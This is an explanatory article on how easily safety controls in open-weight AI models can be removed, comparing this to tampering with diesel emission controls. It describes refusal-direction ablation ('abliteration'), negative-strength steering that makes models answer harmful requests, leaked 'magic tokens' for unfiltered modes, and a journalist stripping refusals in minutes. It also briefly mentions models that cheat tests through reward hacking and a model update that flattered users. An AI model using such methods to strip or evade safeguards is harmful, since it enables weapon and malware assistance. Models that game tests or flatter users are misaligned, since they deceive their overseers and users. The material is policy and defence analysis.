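# Tamper resistance of safety controls in open-weight AI models

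## Open weights, activations and the comparison with engine controls

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. Developers train chat models to decline dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, but anyone who has the weights can weaken or remove that training, and the developer can't stop them. Tamper resistance is how difficult this is, measured by the time, skill and computing it takes and the capability the model loses. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) undoes any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make removing them difficult. A developer preparing a release, or a regulator judging one, has to ask how difficult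 a given safeguard is to remove, and what to do once somebody has removed it.

### What the user receives

A model's weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input text into output text. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 under a permissive licence. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion weights for this model, in a file of about 65 gigabytes that fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Training the large model took 2.1 million hours of processor time, but users only have to download the trained weights.

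Developers usually don't release the training data and training code, so "open-weight" is a better name than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The missing parts hardly matter for tampering, since the weights alone are enough to modify the model.

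With a closed model, the user sends text to the developer's server and gets text back. The developer can screen both, watch for patterns of abuse, check who the customer is and close the account. Some of these tools can ship with an open-weight model, and input and output filters often do. But a filter is a separate program that the user can choose not to run. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai helped write, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede that after release developers cannot observe deployments, detect abuse or trace misuse to its source.

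Flaws in open-weight models are also hard to repair. When the host of a closed model fixes a flaw, every user gets the fix at once, but an improved open-weight model helps only those who switch to it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million downloads a month by early 2026. OpenAI acknowledges in that model's card that once attackers have the weights, the company can neither add protections nor revoke access.

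Two partial remedies remain, takedowns and licence terms. Hosting sites can remove a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes this as a significant barrier to casual misusers but not to motivated ones, who can find copies elsewhere. Licences can forbid harmful uses, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

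So a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterwards. Tse and colleagues conclude that the warning levels for delaying a release should be lower for open-weight models, because no later control will make up for a mistake. They also find some reassurance in the serious hardware and expertise needed to run and fine-tune the largest models, which keeps the risk mostly among well-resourced actors. That is a fair point about running the models, but one person can remove the safeguards once and publish the altered copy for everyone else.

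Open release can still be worthwhile. Hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, speakers of small languages can adapt a model to their language when no company would do it for them, and much safety research needs direct access to the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous.

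### How far open models trail closed ones

Which models count as capable enough changes over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on 3 December 2026. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and trailed by 177 days. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. These lags grow by a day every day until the next open release (Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November), and the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

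Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for hacking and related security skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones, plausibly because developers can train toward questions they can see. The three-month figure may somewhat understate the gap. Even on the longest estimate, a capability that a closed developer guards today with monitoring and account bans reaches downloadable models, which have neither protection, in under a year.

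### Activations and the residual stream

Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can also see and change what happens inside it while it works. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. For every token, it keeps a list of numbers, called an activation, which passes through a stack of layers. The model computes new activations for each text, but its weights stay the same between uses.

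Each layer reads the list and adds something to it, and this running sum is the residual stream. In gpt-oss-120b the list has 2,880 numbers and the stack has 36 layers. A layer writes twice: an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a second step, the MLP, processes each token by itself. If $h_\ell$ is the activation on entering layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some technical detail,

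$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a probability for each possible next token. Because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The same is true of anything an outsider adds to the stream.

An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 2,880 dimensions, one for each number in its list. A direction in that space is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers. Many researchers think models represent concepts in roughly this way, with one direction for each concept.

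### Refusal training and the refusal direction

After its initial training on trillions of tokens, a model continues text but has no settled habit of refusing requests. It learns to refuse in later training, which OpenAI used to teach the gpt-oss models to turn down a wide range of requests, such as those for illicit advice. (OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the initial training data, a separate safeguard that limits what the models know.) Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, so the user of an open-weight model can reverse it with more fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can also erode a model's refusals, so a firm that adapts a model to its own customer-service records may accidentally make the model less likely to refuse.

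Fine-tuning works through examples. A more direct route goes through the activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's activations on harmful requests with its activations on harmless ones. They averaged each group and subtracted:

$$\text{refusal direction} = \text{average } h \text{ on harmful requests} - \text{average } h \text{ on harmless requests}.$$

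Individual requests differ in topic and wording, but averaging cancels most of that variation and leaves the systematic difference between the two groups. In 13 chat models, removing this direction largely stopped refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, so speaking of a single refusal direction is a simplification.

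### Adding a direction and removing one

Two formulas cover most of what people do with such directions. In both, $h$ is an activation and $h'$ is what replaces it. The first adds a steering vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, a direction associated with some behaviour. Researchers usually obtain it by the same subtraction of averages, this time between texts that show the behaviour and texts that do not (*Kernelized Activation Steering*, 2026). The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. At zero the model runs as normal, a larger value pushes harder toward the behaviour, and a negative value pushes away from it. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the push lasts only as long as the software keeps applying it. Doubling $\alpha$ need not double the effect on the output, because the result also depends on the activation itself and on what the remaining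 layers do with it (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026).

The second formula removes a component:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

The direction $r$ has length one, so the product $h \cdot r$, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, is the amount of $h$ that lies along $r$. The formula subtracts that amount along $r$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, an operation called directional ablation.

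A toy example with two numbers per activation instead of 2,880 shows how the operations differ. Let $r$ be (1, 0), and take two activations, (3, 4) and (−1, 4). Adding $r$ with a strength of 2 gives (5, 4) and (1, 4), which are as far apart as before. Removing the component along $r$ gives (0, 4) in both cases. Later layers then receive the same values for both, so if the difference between them marked one request as harmful, that information is lost.

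Ablation can also be made permanent by editing the weights so that no part of the model writes along $r$. Arditi and colleagues proved that this has the same effect as subtracting the component during use. The edit is commonly called abliteration when its purpose is to remove refusal. The permanent form matters more for policy because it produces an ordinary model file that anyone can share and run without special software.

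Defenders can use the same arithmetic. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits weights this way to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger activates. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used both formulas to check that they had found a refusal direction, then measured how strongly questions aligned with it. In one model, questions about hazardous topics aligned about a third as strongly in multiple-choice form as in open-ended form, which helps to explain why the model almost never refused the multiple-choice version.

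### The engine comparison

Owners tamper with diesel engines in the same two ways, by adjusting settings and by removing parts. Before a maker can sell an engine for road use in the United States, it must show that the engine meets emission limits and obtain a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Software and hardware together keep the engine within those limits. A control computer stores the calibrations, which are the settings that govern fuel injection and other operations. In the exhaust system, a filter traps soot, and catalysts convert harmful gases, including nitrogen oxides, into less harmful ones.

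After buying the truck, some owners reprogram the computer, some remove the filter and the catalysts, and many do both, to get more power or avoid the cost of repairs. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* describes numerous companies that made and sold products for doing this. The Clean Air Act prohibits tampering with emission controls. It also prohibits making, selling or installing a defeat device, which is a part or program that bypasses or disables those controls.

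The practice was still common. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) pooled evidence from the agency's civil investigations and was apparently the first attempt to measure the scale of such tampering, according to DieselNet (2020), a publication on diesel emissions. It estimated that between 2009 and 2020 owners and mechanics had disabled or removed the controls on more than 550,000 heavier diesel pickups, about 15 percent of such trucks. Over their lifetimes those trucks will emit more than 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides and 5,000 tons of excess particles. EPA compared the effect on air quality to putting over nine million additional untampered trucks on the road (quoted in Green Car Reports). By that comparison, tampering with one truck harms air quality about as much as adding sixteen intact ones, so a minority of owners can account for most of the pollution.

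The two cases are alike in three ways. First, the maker vouches for the product as it leaves the factory, though an AI developer mostly does so on its own authority. OpenAI, for example, tested gpt-oss-120b against danger thresholds it had written itself. Second, the owner then has full access to the product, out of the maker's sight. Third, the harm from tampering falls on other people, so self-interest does not limit it as it limits the disabling of seat-belt alarms, which mainly endangers the driver. The owner of an altered truck gets more power while others breathe the exhaust, and someone who removes a model's refusals gets the answers while the risk falls on whoever those answers help to attack.

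The comparison has limits, most obviously that a truck can't be copied for free, as model weights can. But engine regulators have worked for decades on a question AI developers now face, which is what controls an owner can reach in practice. Under US rules, the answer depends on the time, cost and tools needed.

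## Deciding which safety controls users can reach

The US test is in 40 CFR 1068.50, a federal regulation on adjustable parameters, which are settings that somebody can change after the engine leaves the factory. It dates from January 2023, when EPA (2023) issued new standards for heavy trucks and smaller changes for other engines. To get a certificate, a maker must show that the engine meets its emission standards across the practically adjustable range, not just at the factory setting. That range covers every setting a user or mechanic can reach within stated limits of time, cost and tools.

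### The engine test, step by step

Under the federal regulations in *General Compliance Provisions for Highway, Stationary, and Nonroad Programs* (eCFR, 2008), the maker first lists the engine's operating parameters, which are features whose design lets someone adjust them to affect performance. The bolts that hold an engine together don't qualify, even though they can be loosened. Software settings that a user can't directly select count together as one parameter.

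The maker then works out whether anyone could practically adjust each physical parameter. The limits depend on the size of the engine:

| Engine power | Who makes the change | Tools | Time | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 kW | Typical user | Ordinary | 15 minutes | $30 |
| 30 to 560 kW | Qualified mechanic | Ordinary | 60 minutes | $60 |
| Above 560 kW | Qualified mechanic | Any available | 60 minutes | No limit |

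The amounts are in 2020 dollars and rise with consumer prices. They exclude the cost of labour and tools, and the time limits exclude shopping for parts and testing the result. For small engines, ordinary tools are those such as screwdrivers, pliers, wrenches and electric drills, plus any tools the maker supplies. For mid-sized engines, they also include any hand tool or supply sold in hardware shops, in parts shops or online.

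EPA doesn't count what it calls extraordinary measures, such as taking off the cylinder head, drilling through a plug or making a special tool to get around a stop. But buying a special tool isn't extraordinary, so a change that took one skilled person weeks to work out can become ordinary once somebody sells a tool for it.

Limits of this kind predate the section. A US rule reproduced by CustomsMobile treats a carburettor's idle screw as adequately sealed if nobody can reach it with simple tools in half an hour or for $20 in 1978 dollars (about $80 in 2020 dollars). An earlier rule for off-road diesels, on FindLaw, gave no figures and depended on whether a part was "normally accessible using ordinary tools". Figures are somewhat arbitrary, but they prevent arguments between the maker and the regulator over what counts as normally accessible.

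A software setting is practically adjustable if an experienced mechanic can change it with any available tool, including a device that alters computer code, no matter how long it takes or how much it costs. Settings count as out of reach only if the maker restricts access to the engine's computer with a password or encryption and has adequate protections against people distributing and using the passwords or keys. The text doesn't specify what happens when someone sells a device that bypasses the password or encryption.

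Another exception covers parameters that nobody can use to raise emissions without making the engine run so badly that operators notice. Presumably the owner would then put the setting back.

If the maker sells software or tools that an outside mechanic could use to reprogram the engine, the range includes every setting those tools can reach. Published instructions can also widen the range, because EPA will assume that owners follow them. EPA can revise the range for a later model year if engines in use are more adjustable than the maker stated. It may buy engines to check, and a maker that deliberately misrepresented how accessible a setting was puts its certificate at risk.

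The provision on tools is awkward for makers because EPA also expects them to help with repairs. In February 2026, EPA reaffirmed that makers of farm machinery and other off-road diesel equipment must provide the tools, software and diagnostic information needed for repairs. A maker can probably meet both requirements with a repair tool that restores the original settings but can't select others.

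Section 1068.50 applies from model year 2027 and is optional for earlier engines, so there is little experience of it yet. The online text, current to 16 June 2026, shows no amendment to the section since January 2023. In July 2026 EPA proposed changes to its truck standards. *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027 and Later* (EPA, 2026) lists the affected parts of the code, and part 1068 is not on the list. However, the list includes parts that set the standards for trucks and off-road diesels. Those parts can override section 1068.50, so how it applies to these engines could still change. The proposal was still under review on 16 November, according to *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026).

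### Six controls in one release

Suppose a developer plans to release a mid-sized chat model with six safety controls. To apply the engine test, the developer needs someone to take the mechanic's place, and a person who already runs such models at home is a reasonable choice. Ordinary tools then include any software that person can download. This example uses the limits for mid-sized engines, an hour and $60, because there are no better ones.

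Researchers can estimate the cost of breaking an AI safeguard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. These attacks were jailbreaks, which use prompts to bypass a model's safeguards and leave its weights unchanged, so estimating the cost of an attack that alters the weights would require separate tests.

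| Control | How a user changes it | Effort | Result under the engine test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions placed before the user's message | Writes a new one or leaves it blank | Seconds | Reachable, as a setting the manual explains |
| Safety-mode token: a string in the system prompt that selects a mode | Enters a different token | Seconds for anyone who knows the token | Reachable, since every selectable mode counts; a secret token is a weak lock |
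| Separate filter model that screens requests and answers | Doesn't run it | Seconds to minutes | Reachable in practice, though engine rules would treat this as removing a part |
| Steering strength | Changes the number or skips the step that applies it | Minutes | Reachable at every value, including zero |
| Refusal trained into the weights | Edits the weights or fine-tunes the model | Minutes with published software | Reachable, because the tools are available and there is no lock |
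| Knowledge left out of training | Gathers the material and trains the model on it | Usually far more than an hour and $60 | Out of reach until someone publishes a retrained copy |

The engine comparison has a gap when applied to the filter, because engine rules treat removing a part differently from adjusting a setting. The maker answers for every setting owners can reach, but it doesn't have to show that the engine runs clean without the catalyst. Instead, the law forbids owners to remove it. Read literally, the test would let the developer assess the model with the filter running and rely on the law to deter users from switching it off. That makes sense only if someone can catch users who do so, and nobody can see what runs on a private machine. A cautious developer should therefore also assess the model with the filter off, as it would for any other setting users can reach.

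The exception for visible damage does not cover steering strength. Although steering a model too strongly can garble its output, a user can remove the control by setting the strength to zero, which does not cause that damage.

The lock exception doesn't apply to refusal training either. An ordinary open-weight file has no password, because the user's software must read the weights to run the model.

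Of the six controls, only missing knowledge is probably out of users' reach. OpenAI did something similar when it filtered hazardous biological material out of the gpt-oss training data. Users have no setting to change and have to supply what the developer left out. That is still possible with enough effort, and one well-resourced group could do the work and share the result.

### Switchable safety modes

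Some controls are adjustable on purpose. A medical service may need frank answers about drugs that a school would rather block, and keeping a separately trained model for each customer is expensive.

*Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to switch between three behaviours. For each risky prompt, the researchers had the base model, Qwen3-8B, write a safe and constructive answer, an unfiltered answer and a refusal. They then fine-tuned it on all three, pairing each behaviour with its own "magic token", a random string in the system prompt. The operator's server inserts the token where users can't see it. If a moderation system flags a request as high-risk, for example, the server can switch the model to refusal for that request. The unfiltered mode is for the operator's own staff, who use it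 to generate harmful text and look for weaknesses.

The switching worked fairly well in English. With the safe token, 95.8 percent of answers were safe and constructive, and with the refusal token, 88.6 percent were refusals. The unfiltered token produced risky answers only 67.8 percent of the time, partly because some of the test prompts were harmless.

The method also saves work, since one round of fine-tuning gave an average safety score of 97.55 out of 100, almost the same as the 97.58 from a two-stage process. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.45, but this comparison slightly favors the method because the score gives full marks for a safe, constructive answer and only half marks for a refusal. The group graded answers with its own classifier, though it agreed with human reviewers on 97.5 percent of 2,540 answers.

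A magic token sets one behaviour for every topic. The same group then built PACT, a finer control that *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes as a layered policy. The model first checks each request against a fixed global policy on critical risks, such as child safety and violent extremism. If the request matches one of these risks, the model either refuses or steers the user towards something constructive, without consulting the operator's policy. Otherwise it uses the operator's own policy in the prompt, which can tell it to comply, redirect or refuse for each category of risk. A medical chatbot could then discuss pharmacology and still block questions about making weapons. The training data included prompts that tried to switch the global policy to "comply", and the model learned to refuse in those cases.

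With only the global policy active, 95.9 percent of PACT's answers on five public benchmarks were safe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored slightly higher, at 97.6 percent, but its helpfulness on two of the benchmarks was only 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Si and colleagues attribute to blanket refusal. Layering can evidently make a model more useful with little loss of safety, as long as nobody changes the weights.

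Keeping the token secret protects a model that runs on a server, because users can't read or replace the system prompt. In the 2025 experiments, a version of the model trained on both English and Chinese policies scored 97.45 in English with the right token for safe mode, 90.83 with random tokens and 93.97 with no system prompt. A wrong guess makes the model slightly less safe but doesn't turn on the unfiltered mode.

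Releasing the weights removes that protection. Users write the system prompt themselves and can try as many tokens as they like without risking an account ban. If one person learns the unfiltered token and posts it, anyone can use it on their own copy. The developer can't change the token in copies people have already downloaded, because the link between token and behaviour is in the weights. In the engine rule's terms, the maker has a password but can't prevent people from distributing or using it.

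The unfiltered behaviour is also in the weights even if nobody finds the token. The English training set contained almost 11,000 unfiltered answers, which probably makes the model easier to fine-tune for harm. Si and colleagues argue that their tokens differ from hidden backdoor triggers because operators use them openly, in secure settings that others can audit. That is reasonable for a hosted service, but a downloaded copy has no such safeguards. A developer that wants switchable modes in an open release should leave out the unfiltered mode and keep it in a private version for testing. Users who discover the remaining tokens could then only choose whether the model redirects or refuses them.

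The group plans to release the PACT models, whose operator policies will be adjustable by design, so the range should include every policy that a user can write. The group describes the global policy as non-overridable, and training may well make it hard to override through prompts. But it is no stronger than any other trained refusal against someone who edits the weights.

### The Financial Times test

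In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice published a test of two widely used open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3 (Curry, 2026, *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes*). A journalist removed Llama 3.3's refusals in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to an alert from the law firm Akerman. The altered model then answered requests that the original had refused, including some about biological agents and malware.

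Ten minutes is well within the hour allowed for a mid-sized engine. That figure excludes the time someone else spent writing the published software, but the engine rule would exclude it too. The exception for visible damage doesn't seem to apply, since Akerman describes the malware as functional. One journalist's success is enough to establish that a control is within reach, but it can't show what share of harmful requests the altered model would answer or how much ability it lost on other tasks.

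### Assessing a control at its weakest setting

EPA may test a vehicle with an adjustable parameter set anywhere in the practically adjustable range, according to the text in J. J. Keller's *1037.115 Other requirements*, so an engine that passes only at its factory setting fails. The equivalent for an open-weight model is to assess each reachable control at its weakest setting. In the six-control example, the tester would leave the system prompt blank, select the least safe mode, turn the filter off, set the steering strength to zero and remove the refusals.

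The tester should weaken all five controls at once. Because the controls overlap, removing either the filter or the model's refusals may make little difference while the other is still in place. Testing the controls one at a time could therefore make each look unnecessary and the model look safe in every test. Weakening them together lets the tester measure what the model itself knows and can do.

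Si and colleagues tested their earlier model TinyR1-Safety-8B, which has switchable modes, and found that 96.7 percent of its answers were safe in one mode and 62.4 percent in another. If users can select either mode, a release decision should be based on the lower figure.

The other engine provisions can also be applied to open-weight models. A developer that publishes fine-tuning software with its model should treat every change the software can make as within users' reach. If altered copies of a model appear soon after release, the developer set the range of reachable changes too narrowly and should widen it for the next model. EPA's revisions likewise apply to later model years, but EPA can also act on engines it has already certified, whereas nobody can recall released weights.

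Many developers will object that this approach gives no credit for any refusal-based safeguard. If a journalist can remove refusals in ten minutes, the assessment treats them as absent, and a developer that spent months on refusal training gets the same result as one that did none. Developers might then stop doing refusal training, which would hurt the many people who use models without modifying them.

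The developer still needs refusal training to pass, because "every setting" includes the one the model ships with, and a chat model that readily gave harmful advice at that setting would fail. But refusal training can't make a model pass if the model is dangerous without it.

EPA also doesn't always require testing under worst-case conditions. Many diesels need regular refills of a fluid that their catalysts use to break down nitrogen oxides. For supplies like this, EPA decides which levels are likely in use and can leave the unlikely ones out of testing. A regulator could treat refusals the same way, giving more weight to the model as shipped if few users alter it. That seems right for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad advice to people in distress, since most of those people will be using an unaltered model. The approach works badly for rare and severe harms, because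 someone who wants help with a biological weapon has a strong reason to alter the model or download an altered copy, even if few other people do.

Stronger refusal training could also count in a model's favour if it took longer to remove, since the test concerns what is practical, not everything that is possible. An hour is probably much too low a limit for a model. A mechanic needs an hour for each truck, whereas one altered copy of a model serves everyone who downloads it. The limit should therefore reflect what a determined specialist would put into the first altered copy, which could be weeks of work and thousands of dollars. Refusals that can be removed in ten minutes fall far short of that, so they shouldn't count in favour of releasing a model that could help someone cause mass casualties.

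## Building an adjustable activation control

An adjustable activation control adds little protection once the weights are public, because users can set it to any value and the release has to be safe at every setting. Developers still have good reasons to build one, since only the operator can change it on a hosted service, and in an open release it protects users who keep the default setting. To build one, the developer has to choose a behaviour, find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to it, and decide where, how strongly and on which requests to apply that direction.

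### Choosing a behaviour and finding its direction

Some behaviours respond to steering much better than others. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with telling the model how to behave, across 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 100. Steering did slightly better than instructions for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misbehaviour such as deception and flattery (71.3 against 69.4). It did much worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), probably because imitation requires facts about the person that a steering vector can't supply. Because refusal is a tendency, it is a good candidate for an adjustable control.

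Bas and Novak computed each direction in the usual way, by subtracting averages. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for the opposite or something neutral, then paired each prompt with 20 questions. Larger sets of examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed. Across the 50 behaviours, the distance between the two groups of examples had almost no correlation (−0.045) with how well the vector steered. A developer therefore can't judge a vector by inspecting it and has to try it on the model.

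A direction can also be built from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, trained one with 65,536 features and combined a few of them into each steering vector. The vectors were meant to make the model write one of seven types of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives, without naming the type in the prompt. At the best setting, an AI judge recognised the intended type more than 90 percent of the time for four of the seven types. Fluency fell as the steering strength rose, which is the same trade-off as in the simpler method.

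### Where to steer, and how hard

Developers mostly steer the middle layers. *PatchBench* (2026), for example, leaves out the first and last quarters of the layers. They also choose which tokens to steer. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) steers only the first token of the answer, because the opening largely determines what follows.

A push that is too weak has no effect. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a push about 15 percent as long as the activation itself, because one of about 4 percent was too small to distinguish from noise. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* never moves an activation further than its distance to the average accepted request or the average refused one, whichever is nearer. A longer push may produce activations unlike any in the examples.

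Setting the control too high causes two kinds of damage. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) amplified refusal in two small Qwen models. In the larger one, refusal of unsafe requests peaked at 90 to 95 percent and then fell to almost zero as the strength increased, apparently because the intervention had disrupted the model's reasoning. Refusal of safe requests also rose, to about 52 percent on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound risky. A developer who tested only unsafe requests might choose the peak setting and release a model that refuses about half of the XSTest questions.

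Steering also makes the text worse. Across all their trials, Bas and Novak measured an average coherence score of 49 for steered answers, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Relevance fell to 44, from around 80, because steered models often ignored the user's question and acted out the trait instead.

### Steering only the risky requests

Always-on steering has these drawbacks for every user. *PatchBench* includes an always-on refusal vector for comparison, which works well at making the model refuse harmful prompts but noticeably degrades its answers to harmless ones. To avoid this, several methods steer selectively, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) briefly reviews them. Conditional Activation Steering uses the pattern of activations to decide whether to steer. SafeSwitch uses a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, AdaSteer varies the steering strength from request to request,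 and AlphaSteer learns a steering adjustment designed to leave harmless requests unaffected.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) gives a complete rule of this kind for languages with little training data, in which models often fail to refuse. A classifier scores each request. If the score is above a threshold, the software adds the refusal direction to the model's activations, and otherwise it removes their component along that direction. The removal should reduce false refusals, but it also turns off refusal for any harmful request the classifier misses, which makes those misses more serious. It would be safer to leave the activations unchanged for unflagged requests.

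The threshold can also go into the steering formula itself. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, define a cap and a floor. If $p = h \cdot v$ is the component of the activation along a direction $v$ of length one, and $\tau$ is the threshold, then

$$\text{cap: } h' = h - \max(0,\, p - \tau)\,v \qquad\qquad \text{floor: } h' = h + \max(0,\, \tau - p)\,v .$$

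The cap lowers any component above $\tau$ to $\tau$, and the floor raises any component below $\tau$ to $\tau$. Activations already within the limit don't change. Meek and colleagues used the cap against reward hacking, in which a model cheats to pass a test. The cap reduced the cheating and disturbed the model less than adding the same vector everywhere.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) used capping to keep a model close to its usual assistant character when prompts pushed it toward another role. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60 percent with no loss on four capability tests. A floor on the refusal direction must be set below the level at which the model refuses, or apply only to flagged requests, because otherwise the model would refuse everything.

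### Reversed signs

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) explains that a refusal vector applied at negative strength moves activations toward the average for harmless requests, and the model complies. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) tests refusal vectors with a positive sign to make a model refuse harmless instructions and with a negative sign to make it answer harmful ones.

A developer who releases a model with an adjustable refusal control also gives attackers a way to reduce refusals. This adds little to what attackers can already do, since anyone with the weights can find a refusal direction without much compute.

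The sign can also be wrong by accident. A direction detects a behaviour well if texts that show the behaviour have a larger component along it than texts that don't. Pushing along such a direction sometimes produces less of the behaviour, although developers usually assume it will produce more. In a roughly similar way, holding a lighter to a thermostat's sensor turns the heating off, even though the sensor measures the room's warmth accurately.

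In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found vectors that detect a concept but steer the model away from it. These appeared in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, for five concepts that included refusal and truthfulness. The steering was applied to individual attention heads, the parts of an attention step that run in parallel. One vector for wealth-seeking in a Qwen model scored 0.97 at telling wealth-seeking texts from the others (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but steering toward it made the model less inclined to seek wealth.

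They also devised a check that doesn't require the model to write anything. It pushes one head and measures how later heads that detect the same concept respond. If they respond as though the concept were absent, the sign is probably wrong. The check classified 82 percent of 90 vectors correctly, and flipping the signs it flagged improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. It is useful for screening many vectors, but an 18 percent error rate is too high for a safety control. Before release, the developer should test the control at several positive and negative strengths and read the model's answers.

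### How a tone vector can switch off refusal

A dial for some other behaviour can weaken refusal too. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component of its activation along the refusal direction $r$ exceeds 2.5, and a harmful request produces 4. The developer adds a dial for a friendlier tone. Its vector $t$ has length 5, and its cosine with $r$ is −0.4. (The cosine measures how far two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones.) The tone vector's component along $r$ is its length times the cosine:

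$$t \cdot r = 5 \times (-0.4) = -2, \qquad 4 - 2 = 2 < 2.5 .$$

The model now answers the harmful request, although nobody touched its refusal training. To repair the vector, the developer subtracts the part that lies along $r$:

$$t' = t - (t \cdot r)\,r = t + 2r .$$

The repaired vector has no component along $r$, so the request produces 4 again and the model refuses. The vector's length is about 4.6, so it keeps most of the push toward a friendlier tone.

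With the original vector, the component at strength $\alpha$ is $4 - 2\alpha$, and refusal fails once $\alpha$ reaches 0.75. For a less obviously harmful request that starts at 3, refusal fails at 0.25. If the tone control is set to −1 instead, the component for a harmless request rises from 1 to 3, and the model refuses the request.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in six real models of 3 to 32 billion parameters: four sizes of Qwen2.5, one Llama and one Gemma. They built vectors for traits such as openness, self-awareness and a tendency to hallucinate, none of them explicitly about refusal. They applied each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 through zero to 1.5, and measured how many of 100 harmful requests the model answered. They submitted each request once as written and once in each of two simple jailbreak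 templates.

Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was typically under 15 points, so the vectors mainly helped weak attacks succeed. A vector's effect was hard to predict from its trait. Steering toward flattery generally made models easier to attack, as one might guess, but steering toward cooperation with other AI systems made them harder to attack.

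Overlap with the refusal direction was a much better predictor of a steering vector's effect on attack success. Li and colleagues compared each vector's cosine with the refusal direction to that effect for one of the jailbreak templates. In every model except the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, the cosine explained at least 85 percent of the variation. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made attacks easier, as in the toy example. Each fit has only one point per steering vector, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

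The relationship was steepest in the largest model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, where a 0.1 difference in cosine went with a difference of about 19 points in attack success per unit of strength, compared with under 4 points in the Llama model. The audit takes this as a sign that larger models are more sensitive. Part of the difference may come from the units, because a strength of 1 doesn't change activations by the same amount in every model.

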